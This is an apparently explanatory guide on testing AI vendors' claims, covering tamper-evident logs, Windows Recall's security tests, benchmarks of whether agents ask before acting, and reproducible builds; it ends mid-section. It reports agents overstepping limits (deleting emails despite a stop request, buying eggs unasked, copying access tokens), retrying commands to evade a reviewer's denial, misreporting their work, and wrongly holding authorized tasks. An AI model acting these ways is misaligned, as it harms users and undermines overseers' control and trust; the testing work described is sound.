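
A vendor's log is good evidence of conduct that counts against the vendor. xAI had no reason to make Grok Build log repository uploads that it hadn't queued, so the entries wetlink found are strong evidence that it did queue some. An empty log would have been weak evidence that it queued none, because xAI both built the uploader and decided what the program would log.

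An admission is still evidence only of what it specifically states. For example, a transcript showing that a user gave approval does not show what was on the approval screen.

A second problem with files on a user's own device is that the user can edit them, so a vendor can claim that the user added any embarrassing log entries. Giving someone else the file's hash on the day of the test makes it possible to show that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that it wasn't edited earlier.

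### What hash chains and outside storage add

Companies that keep audit logs can make later edits detectable with a hash chain. When the program writes an entry, it computes a hash from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it. For entry 12:

> hash 12 = H(entry 12, hash 11)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone later changes entry 12, its text no longer matches hash 12. If they also replace hash 12, hash 13 becomes wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

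But anyone who controls the whole file can recompute all the later hashes or cut off the last few entries. The chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent hash. If a vendor sends its customer the hash of entry 500, the customer can detect any later change to the first 500 entries. Copying the entries to storage outside the vendor's control is better, because the customer can then read the originals. Public transparency logs for server software use the same idea.

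Neither method can reveal an event that the program never logged. If an agent reads 40 files but logs only 37, the 37 entries still form a valid chain, and the outside copy is missing the same three. The tamper-proof log that Anthropic promises for staff access to retained conversations also has this limit. It can expose a deleted entry, but not access through a route that creates no entry. The same is true of logs that companies are legally required to keep.

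### Windows Recall and its first database

Windows Recall shows how much a product's local files can reveal about a vendor's claims. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for the new Copilot+ PCs. Recall saves a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search for anything they have seen.

*Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature* (Meyer, 2024) quotes Microsoft's statement that Recall's data is "only stored locally" and that an attacker would need physical access to the device, and would have to unlock it and sign in. The BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* reports the same assurance. Microsoft also said that Recall encrypted its snapshots.

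The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Recall running before its release and examined what it stored. He reported in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall did process all its data on the device, but saved the extracted text in an ordinary database in the user's folder, readable by anyone who could open the file. He could also open it from another account on the same computer. Willison (2024) summarized the results on June 1.

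The encryption was real and would have stopped a thief who removed the disk from a laptop. But once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the owner runs, including malware. Beaumont ran a common data-stealing program on the test machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the program had stolen the Recall data. Since malware can arrive over the internet, the test refuted the claim that an attacker needed physical access.

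The database also kept text from messages that the user had deleted. Several days of activity took up about 90 KB, so a tester looking only for large uploads would have missed the theft.

In its June 2024 *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, Microsoft promised to change Recall so that it would be off unless the user turned it on, viewing the history would require Windows Hello (sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN), and Windows would decrypt snapshots only after that sign-in. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search database. On June 13, it postponed the general release and limited the preview to volunteer testers.

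### The redesign and its encryption

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a more thorough redesign. Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key and handles the keys inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. After the user signs in with Windows Hello, the enclave releases only the data the user asks for, and the authorization expires after a while. Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025.

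Alexander Hagenah, who had also extracted data from the first version, tested the new one and published the results in April 2026. He found the encryption sound and called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The weak point was the program that displays the history, which runs outside the enclave. Once the user had signed in to Recall, other software running under the same account could get the decrypted screenshots and text through that program, without administrator rights. Hagenah says malware could quietly copy everything Recall has captured, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026).

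Microsoft reviewed Hagenah's report for about a month and closed the case on April 3, stating that the behavior "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall." On the main finding, this is a fair reading of the September 2024 description, where Microsoft had written that Recall's interface runs outside the enclave and that outside processes receive data after authorization. But Microsoft had also written there that the time limit "restricts attempts by latent malware" to exploit a user's sign-in, and Hagenah's tool did exploit it. A user worried about malware gets much less protection than the word "enclave" suggests.

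iTnews reports that Hagenah could also extract screenshots and read some metadata without signing in to Windows Hello. This finding is smaller but harder to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that snapshots are "available only after you authenticate using Windows Hello credentials". If others can reproduce the result, that statement is false. iTnews lists this finding separately from the disclosure that Microsoft reviewed and reports no response from Microsoft to it.

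Hagenah could also delete Recall data without signing in, so a missing snapshot is not evidence that something never appeared on the screen.

### The sensitive-data filter

Recall has a filter, on by default, that is meant to keep data such as passwords and card numbers out of its snapshots. The filter is easier to test than Recall's encryption, because anyone with a suitable computer can display invented passwords and card numbers and check what Recall saved.

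In December 2024, Avram Piltch tested Microsoft Recall's filter for sensitive information and found that it worked only on two shopping sites (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*). Recall also captured card numbers typed into a custom web form, according to gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024).

Piltch repeated the test for The Register in August 2025, after the relaunch. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* reports that the filter usually worked when a word such as "password" or "pay" was on the screen. The filter missed an unlabeled list of usernames and passwords, and a bank page showing the balance and transactions. TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?* judges the filter much better than in the first test. Piltch also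 used a PIN to view the snapshots remotely, so someone who learns the PIN may not need physical access to the computer.

These misses are consistent with Microsoft's promise, which is only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such data. According to TechRadar, Microsoft admits that the filter can miss things. A list of individual failures doesn't show how often the filter fails or under what conditions. A better test would show Recall 20 invented card numbers with the label "Card number" and the same 20 without it, in the same font and program. The difference in how many numbers the filter caught would measure how much it depends on the label.

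### Inspecting Recall today

The redesign has also made Recall's files harder to audit. In 2024, a researcher could open the database and read it. Now the files are encrypted, and users depend mainly on Microsoft's own viewer to see what they contain. In the European Economic Area, users can also export their snapshots, decrypt them with a personal code, and examine the images outside Recall. Employers can block these exports on the computers they manage.

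The user can still use a canary to check whether Recall keeps snapshots of deleted documents. This involves displaying a document that contains a unique phrase, deleting the document and searching for the phrase in Recall a week later. If Recall finds it, the snapshot remained after the document was deleted. That would be consistent with Microsoft's statement that, unless an administrator sets a time limit, Recall deletes old snapshots only when it runs out of its allotted space. The default allotment is 150 GB on a computer with a 1 TB disk.

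To test Microsoft's claim that Recall's snapshots never leave the device, a tester needs to record the device's network traffic. Some traffic is normal, because Recall occasionally downloads icons and other details from websites that appear in the snapshots. A request for a bank's icon is therefore not evidence of an upload, although the network's operator can see that Recall has contacted the bank's site.

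## Testing whether an agent asks before it acts

How to test an agent's promise to ask before acting depends on what makes the agent stop. Some products have a permission gate, a software rule that blocks an action until the user approves it, whatever the model decides. Others rely on the model to ask. A tester can check a gate by trying each type of action, because ordinary software normally does the same thing every time under the same conditions. A model may ask nine times and act without asking the tenth, so only repeated trials can show how reliable it is.

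### Finding out what stops the agent

Many products combine automatic pauses with a model that is expected to ask before it acts. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, is an early example. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the program paused automatically on certain sensitive websites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. A tester could have checked this by switching to another tab. But OpenAI relied on the model to ask before it made a purchase or sent an email.

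OpenAI still trains its models to ask before they act. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the model's standing instructions include a confirmation policy, which describes when to ask. Developers can supply their own policy, so two products built on the same model may ask in different situations.

Some coding agents have a second model review proposed actions. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gives Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex and auto mode in Claude Code as examples. The reviewer's verdict can vary even if the software sends it every risky command, so testing these agents also requires repeated trials. Claude in Chrome's "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude judges for itself when to ask, requires repeated trials too.

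If the vendor doesn't explain the mechanism, the tester can tell the agent to do a task without asking for confirmation. If the action goes through, no gate covers it in that mode. If a fixed dialog with buttons still appears, it probably comes from a gate. A question in the chat whose wording changes each time probably comes from the model.

### Checking a gate

A gate usually guards a particular tool, not an outcome. An agent might be able to delete a file with its file tool, a terminal command or a storage service's website, and the gate might cover only one of these. The tester should therefore list the routes to each outcome and try all of them:

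1. Request the action and leave the dialog unanswered for a few minutes. Nothing should happen.
2. Decline. The action should not happen, and the agent should not reach the same result another way.
3. Request it again and approve. The recipient, amount or file should match what the dialog showed.
4. Request another action of the same type. If no dialog appears, check whether the first approval was meant to cover it.

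The second step needs repeating even when the gate works, because the model decides what to do after a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which each run began just after Auto-review had denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error instead, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

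### Setting up repeated trials

In some trials the agent will act without asking when it should have asked, so the test should not involve anything that matters to anyone. The tester needs a virtual machine, a new email account, a second account to receive messages, and copies of unimportant files. For purchases, a shop in test mode is safest, but a prepaid card with a few dollars also works if the tester is willing to lose the money.

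The actions should differ in how easily the user can reverse them, what a mistake costs and who sees the result:

| Action | Reversible? | Cost of a mistake | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the trash | Yes | Almost none | Only the user |
| Permanently delete a file | No | The file | Only the user |
| Move a meeting | Yes | Some confusion | The guests |
| Make a document public | Partly, since someone may have copied it | Possibly high | Anyone with the link |
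| Send an email | Usually not | Depends on the content | The recipient |
| Place an order | Sometimes | Money | The shop |

For each action, the tester writes several tasks in which the agent should ask first and several in which it shouldn't need to. Before the first run, the tester uses the vendor's wording to decide which tasks require a question. If the vendor promises that the agent will ask before "each action", every action requires one. If the promise covers "actions of consequence", the tester has to decide which actions count.

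Each trial then goes like this:

1. Restore the virtual machine and test accounts to their starting state and open a new session, so that an earlier approval can't carry over.
2. Give the agent the task, and don't volunteer anything further.
3. If it asks, reply from a script. A plain "No" shows whether the agent respects a refusal.
4. Record whether the agent asked and what it did, using evidence from outside the agent.

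The outside evidence could be the second account's inbox, the shop's order page or a file monitor like the one used to check whether a log is complete. A screen recording shows when the user approved the action. If the email arrived at 10:02 and the approval came at 10:03, the agent sent the email before the user approved it.

An agent's own summary is not enough to show what it did. In a separate test, OpenAI gives its models coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and measures how often they misrepresent their work in the final message, for example by reporting actions they never completed. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

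### Counting missed and needless questions

An agent that asks before every click never misses a question, but few people would want to use it. A test should therefore report two rates:

| | Agent asked | Agent acted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| A question was necessary | Correct | Missed question |
| No question was necessary | Needless question | Correct |

The missed-question rate is the number of missed questions divided by the number of trials in the top row. The needless-question rate is the number of needless questions divided by the number of trials in the bottom row. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish an agent that spends money without asking from one that asks whether it may open a folder.

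Users value some interruptions. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised error-prone agents and corrected their mistakes. When the agent paused for confirmation at chosen points instead of only at the end, tasks took 13.54% less time on average, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the pauses. But one of the eight participants in an earlier study said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task without an agent.

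Needless questions can also be more common than unsafe actions. Serdar and Mertayak showed models 106 workplace scenarios, each with a proposed action and the available evidence, and asked whether to proceed or hold. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held authorized work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time. In one scenario, an agent was about to send a debt notice that signed checks had confirmed was lawful and correct. The case resembled a well-known scandal over unlawful debt notices, and 24 of the 30 combinations held the notice. When the original labels were replaced with the majority labels of three other people, the two rates became 41.1% and 0.36%, so the exact figures depend on the labels, but wrongly holding work was the more common error under both sets. These models only judged actions, and they may behave differently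 when they have to carry them out.

### How many clean runs are enough

As with clean network recordings, the chance that all *n* trials are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the rate at which the agent fails to ask. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

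| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 2% failure rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Ten trials without a failure are therefore weak evidence. An agent that fails 2% of the time would still pass 50 trials in a row more than a third of the time, and someone who gives it 20 such tasks a day would see a failure every two or three days on average.

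One failure refutes a promise that the agent always asks, but the tester may still want to know how often the agent fails to ask. One failure in 100 trials gives an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 4.7%.

Here too, the formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the use the tester cares about. Running one prompt 300 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but little information about others. If an agent always asks before sending email but never before changing who can see a document, 300 email trials would not detect the problem. If the tester divides the 300 trials equally among six types of action, each type gets 50, and the bound for each is 5.8% rather than 1%.

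Spreading trials over many different tasks is usually better than repeating a few tasks many times. In the benchmark described next, the most consistent model gave the same answer all five times in 93.6% of scenarios, so repeating a prompt added little, but the least consistent model did so in 52.6%. Running each of 60 tasks five times would reveal both inconsistent answers and tasks on which the agent reliably fails.

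### DelegationBench: judging and acting

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether what models say about when to ask matches what they do. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times, for 7,800 judgments in total.

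Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Other pairs change whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake or who will see the result.

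Three computer science students also labeled the scenarios, and the models agreed with their majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. Such a score can mean little. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that mostly looked for risky words, and it agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Including pairs helps a tester catch this problem, because an agent that asks before both moving something to the trash and permanently deleting it may be reacting to a word such as "delete" and not to the risk.

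The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user hadn't, the models chose to act 78.3 to 100 percentage points less often. They chose to act 16.7 to 63.3 points less often when the action was irreversible. Whether other people could see the action made almost no difference for most models.

The results also depended on how the question was asked. Across five versions of the same question, including one with a reordered menu and one with no menu, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act changed by up to 52.5 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, the largest change was 4.2 points. Anyone testing a product should therefore use several wordings for each task, since a result from one may not hold for another.

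The most important result for testers came when the models had to do the tasks themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools and a way to ask the user a question. All ten models asked less often than they had when judging. These are six of them:

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
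| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had agreed with the students most often, but it also had the largest drop. Asking a chatbot "Would you check with me before deleting this?" is therefore a poor substitute for giving it a file to delete and seeing whether it checks.

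The drop doesn't measure how often the models failed to ask permission when they should have. When acting, the models didn't see the proposed action and could choose a different one, including a safer one that needed no permission. The instructions also didn't mention permission, and the answer format was different. The experiment can't separate these causes.

Explicit rules made a large difference. Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which a written policy determined the right decision. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. In all six errors, the model asked when it didn't need to. The three models also made the right decision at all 17 points adapted from a test of retail service agents. Users who want an agent to ask are therefore better off writing "Ask me before you send any email"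 than "Be careful with my email". But the tests were short and kept the rule close at hand, so they don't show that a model will still follow it after an hour of work.

The main weakness of DelegationBench is its standard of comparison, the labels from three students. All three agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and on seven there was no majority. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.543 for whether to act and 0.437 for all four responses. Technically trained students may also differ from other users. The scenarios are invented, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else. The comparison between judging and acting is more robust because it doesn't depend on the students' labels.

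### AuthorizationBench: ordinary tasks that go too far

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions during a whole task, which DelegationBench can't show. They built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 real cases of agents overstepping. They turned each case into a task with an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user had not authorized, then varied the tasks to make 286. They deliberately left out any permission gate, so the agent could take the unauthorized actions, but it could always finish the task without them.

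The test covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations and was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort.

The harness made a difference too. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in each of two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. A tester should therefore test the product people will use, not another product built on the same model.

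Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, since a simulated user refused any unauthorized proposal. Or the agents may have asked more often on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone attributes the difference to asking.

Nobody has to attack an agent to make it overstep. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. The ordinary pressures are easy to reproduce at home:

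- The instruction is vague about where to stop, such as "sort out my inbox".
- An urgent-looking item that the user didn't mention sits next to the ones they did.
- The permitted method takes more steps than a shortcut.
- An old instruction appears to apply but no longer does.
- There is so much material that the agent may lose track of an early limit.

The 19.2% does not estimate how often products overstep in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues designed every task around a temptation, and a product with a permission gate might have blocked some of the actions. But they counted only the unauthorized actions on each task's list, so the true rate in these runs could be higher. Another model judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of 100. Runs were limited to five minutes, so the test would miss failures that appear only in long sessions.

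No list of actions will cover everything an agent might do. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, summarizes a case from OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 searched hidden credential caches and copied access tokens between machines to restart a job. Few testers would have thought to list that, so at the end of each run they should check for any unexpected change to the accounts and machine, as well as for the actions on their list.

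### The vendors' own figures

OpenAI has published confirmation rates since Operator. On 607 tasks, OpenAI found that the agent asked 92% of the time when a question was necessary, so it missed about one in 12. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) breaks out the most serious actions, and the GPT-5.6 card does something similar:

| System | Payments | High-stakes messages | Wider measure |
|---|---|---|---|
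| Operator (January 2025) | Not reported | Not reported | 92% overall |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% overall |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (July 2026 card) | 100% | 100% | 94% for general confirmations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 99% | 93% for general confirmations |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Still, the figures show no clear improvement in the wider measure. They also don't measure needless questions, since an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Without the number of trials, a reader can't calculate how high the true failure rate could be despite a perfect score.

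In September 2026, OpenAI reported a harder test, in which agents worked in realistic email, sales and project management software with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar items. It measured how often something unwanted happened, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default:

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
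|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy's explicit rules cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths but didn't eliminate them. A developer who leaves the policy out could get a much less careful agent from the same model.

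The table also shows that how an agent handles one type of action reveals little about how it handles another. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests but took destructive actions in only 2.9%, so testing only deletions would have been badly misleading. Results also vary between tests of the same type of action. Sol asked before 98% of payments in July's evaluation, yet made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of these harder tests even with the policy. OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in its tests of restrictions doesn't show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

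### Eggs and an inbox

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI had said that Operator was meant to ask before completing a purchase, so this one order showed that it didn't always ask. The failure was unsurprising, because OpenAI's own test had found that Operator didn't ask in 8% of the cases where it should have. A block on the final payment button would have stopped the order whatever the model decided.

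A year later, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a more instructive failure. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without approval. It began deleting emails anyway and continued when Yue messaged it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The agent had worked well for some time on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation to keep working, and it lost the instruction to wait. If so, more trials on the small inbox would not have exposed the problem, because they were too short. A better test would use thousands of disposable emails, give the instruction only at the start, and check halfway through whether the agent still asks before acting. The tester should also try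 to stop the agent from another device while it works.

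## Checking that the program matches its published source code

Recordings and repeated trials show what a product did in the cases someone tried. Source code, the text that programmers write, can also show what it would do in cases no tester thought of. But a computer runs a binary, the file a compiler produces from the source, and a vendor could publish one version of the code and distribute a binary made from another. Reading the published source is a check on the installed program only if someone has confirmed that the program was built from that source.

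After xAI published Grok Build's source code in July 2026, a developer downloaded version 0.2.102 of the official Mac program and looked up the commit listed as its origin. According to the developer's analysis, *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), that commit was not in the public repository. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which published code, if any, the program came from, though this isn't evidence that xAI hid anything.

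### Rebuilding a program

The most direct way to connect source and binary is to compile the source again and compare the results. This works only if the build is reproducible, which, as Reproducible Builds defines it, requires the same source code, build environment and instructions. The steps are:

1. Turn off automatic updates, save a copy of the official program and compute its hash.
2. Find the exact source it came from. Many programs print a version number and a commit when run with `--version`.
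3. Recreate the vendor's build environment, including the versions of the compiler and libraries.
4. Compile the program twice and compare the two results. If they differ, the build process itself introduces variation, and the tester has to remove it before comparing anything with the vendor's file.
5. Compare the result with the official program.

If the hashes match, the official program is the one this source produces. If they don't, the tester has learned very little, because the hashes don't show how the files differ. The free tool diffoscope unpacks both files and lists the differences. Most have dull causes:

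| Cause of a mismatch | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| The compiler wrote the date and time into the file | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that gives build tools a fixed date |
| The file contains the name of the folder or user | Build in a folder with the same name, or tell the compiler to leave it out |
| The compiler or a library has a different version | Install the versions the vendor used |
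| The build handled files in a different order, or used another language or time zone | Sort the files and fix these settings |
| The build used random values | Fix the starting value of the random number generator |
| The vendor signed the official file | Remove the signature before comparing |

An outsider's build never exactly matches the vendor's signed program, because outsiders don't have the vendor's signing key. Reproducible Builds' *Making plans* therefore recommends that vendors provide a documented script for removing signatures, simple enough for reviewers to understand. Otherwise, reviewers might not notice if the script also removed a difference that matters.

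GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that finding out whether a difference is harmless can take real work. The size of the difference doesn't settle the question, because changing one byte can reverse a condition, so that a program uploads files when a setting is off instead of on.

### Public source, build provenance and reproducible builds

Vendors sometimes present published code as if it settled what users are running. Build provenance, a signed record of where a program came from, is stronger evidence, and a successful rebuild is stronger still:

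| Assurance | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public source | That nobody outside the company can read the published code | Whether the distributed program came from that code |
| Build provenance | That someone swapped the file after the recorded build system signed for it | Whether that system was itself compromised |
| Reproducible build, rebuilt by outsiders | That the vendor's build system added something the source doesn't produce | Whether the source, libraries or compiler contain something harmful |

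An ordinary code signature shows less than any of these. Apple's signing system, for example, can show that a Mac program came from xAI, but not which source code xAI built it from.

### Grok Build

Grok Build has public source, but outsiders could not reproduce the distributed program when the developer examined it in July.

The first obstacle is finding the source code for the right version. xAI develops Grok Build in a private repository and periodically copies the code to the public one. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026), the code xAI first published was numbered 0.1.220-alpha.4, although cereblab had already tested version 0.2.93. A day later, xAI updated the public code to 0.2.101 and added a file called `SOURCE_REV`, which records the matching commit in the private repository.

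That file explains part of the developer's finding. A private commit wouldn't normally appear in the public history, so its absence there is unsurprising. But the commit didn't match `SOURCE_REV` either, and that is the useful comparison. The program and the published code may have come from neighboring releases. Someone could check later copies for a `SOURCE_REV` that matches an official program, but xAI copies the code only periodically, so some releases may have no match.

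A matching version number doesn't prove that a program was built from the published source code. On August 15, xAI changed the public code but left the version at 1.0.4, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026). At least two different sets of source code therefore have that number.

The second obstacle is the build environment. In SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the repository's introductory page, xAI specifies the Rust compiler version and gives a command for a release build:

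> `cargo build -p xai-grok-pager-bin --release`

But one build tool, `protoc`, can come from the download xAI specifies or from a copy already on the machine, which could produce a different result. The page also has no instructions for comparing the finished program with the official one. As of July 19, the developer had found no release tag, complete build recipe or signed record connecting the official program to a public commit. Nobody appears to have published a successful reproduction since.

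Even if the program matched its published source code, reviewing that code would be a large job. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust, excluding blank lines and comments. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks. AI can speed this up, and Willison used Claude Code to navigate the code. xAI published the code in a single commit, so reviewers couldn't see what it had changed after the recordings. The commit behind version 0.2.93 isn't in the public history, so outsiders can't read the code that made the uploads.

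Outsiders also can't publicly report a mismatch on the repository, because xAI has disabled issues and pull requests there (Vaughan, 2026, *Grok Build Goes Open Source*).

A simpler way for users to run the code they can read is to compile Grok Build themselves. Other people have published modified versions. A list in the discussion under skp1995's *Grok Build is open source* includes one that removes xAI's telemetry and blocks automatic updates. Anyone who downloads a ready-made copy of a modified version would still need to check that its distributor built it from the published source.

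### Codex and Confer

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is also open source, and at least some of its files have build provenance. For example, OpenAI's page *Pinned Codex CLI runtime for the Python SDK* on the Python package index PyPI includes a signed record for a Windows package of version 0.131.0a9. The record lists the package's hash, the public commit and the automated workflow that published it, `rust-release.yml`. It also has an entry in the transparency log of Sigstore, a public signing service.

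A user can compute the hash of the downloaded package and compare it with the record. A match rules out the possibility that someone built the file on a laptop and uploaded it by hand under OpenAI's name. However, this type of record shows only that the workflow published the package. To confirm that the workflow also compiled the program from that commit, someone has to read the workflow file.

The record also covers only that package. According to OpenAI, Codex's standalone installer downloads from OpenAI's own server by default and uses GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the source, only as a backup. A user who installed Codex that way needs a record for the file the installer downloaded. OpenAI also signs Codex's Linux programs through Sigstore, partly to avoid having to create a private signing key. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a way to reproduce Codex bit for bit.

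Some developers consider provenance insufficient for their users. Journalists and activists use Dangerzone, a program that makes suspicious documents safe to open. Its developers build its software images every night on GitHub's machines. Pyrgiotis (2026), in *Who's reproducing the reproducible images*, explains that the developers can't just trust GitHub to build the images correctly, and that users should be able to check for themselves.

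*Attestable builds* (2025) proposes a way to avoid trusting the build service. The build runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operator. The build system downloads the source code and commits to its hash before compiling. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the system that booted, the source hash and the finished program, and the statement goes into a transparency log. The build doesn't have to produce identical results every time, but users have to trust the hardware.

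Confer, a private AI chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, advertises reproducible builds for its server software. openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of Confer's build repository, calls the result a "fully reproducible Linux image", meaning the complete contents of a server's disk. Anyone with the build tool Nix can build the image by running `nix develop` and then `make build`. They can then compare the hash of the whole file system, included in the output, with Confer's signed entry in a transparency log. They also need remote attestation to check that Confer's servers have loaded that image.

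Confer's promise is stronger than anything xAI or OpenAI offers for its coding agent, but it still needs testing. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* distinguishes a reproducible build from a verified one, which independent parties have rebuilt. Confer states in its repository that third parties can reproduce every build in the log, but does not state that anyone has. The image also includes Ubuntu and NVIDIA's drivers. Ubuntu's packages normally arrive compiled, and parts of NVIDIA's drivers are closed source, so a matching rebuild would show that Confer built the image from the stated components, but not that anyone had read all their code.

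Reproducibility doesn't replace a good explanation of the design either. According to LLMBase's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike brings encryption technology to Meta AI*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson called Confer "probably the best private AI solution, all things considered" but noted gaps in its documentation of the architecture and the attacks it is meant to resist.

### Thompson's compiler

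A matching hash shows that the source and the build tools produce the official program. If the tools are malicious, everyone who uses them will get the same malicious program and the same hash.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could contain an attack that doesn't appear in its source code. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see the change. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source. The source is now clean, but any new compiler built from it with the compromised one still contains the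 attack.

Rebuilding can expose this only if it is done with an unrelated compiler. David A. Wheeler developed this idea into a test called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source and compilation is deterministic, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways.

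Rebuilding ordinary programs with different tools also helps. In *Matching Hashes*, 0xB10C (2026) used the build system Nix to produce a copy of Bitcoin Core 31.0 with the same hash as the official Linux program, which its developers had built with a different system, Guix. An attack hidden in only one of the two systems would probably have caused a mismatch. This was a three-year side project, so few users will do it themselves. It is more practical for several organizations to rebuild the same software and publish their hashes, as the conference talk *Lila decentralized reproducible builds verification for the NixOS ecosystem* proposes. Users can then check whether the hashes match.

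These checks don't detect harmful code that is openly in the source or in a library. If a library is malicious, a reproducible build will still include it. Users still depend on someone reading the code and noticing the problem.

### Inspecting Claude Code without published source

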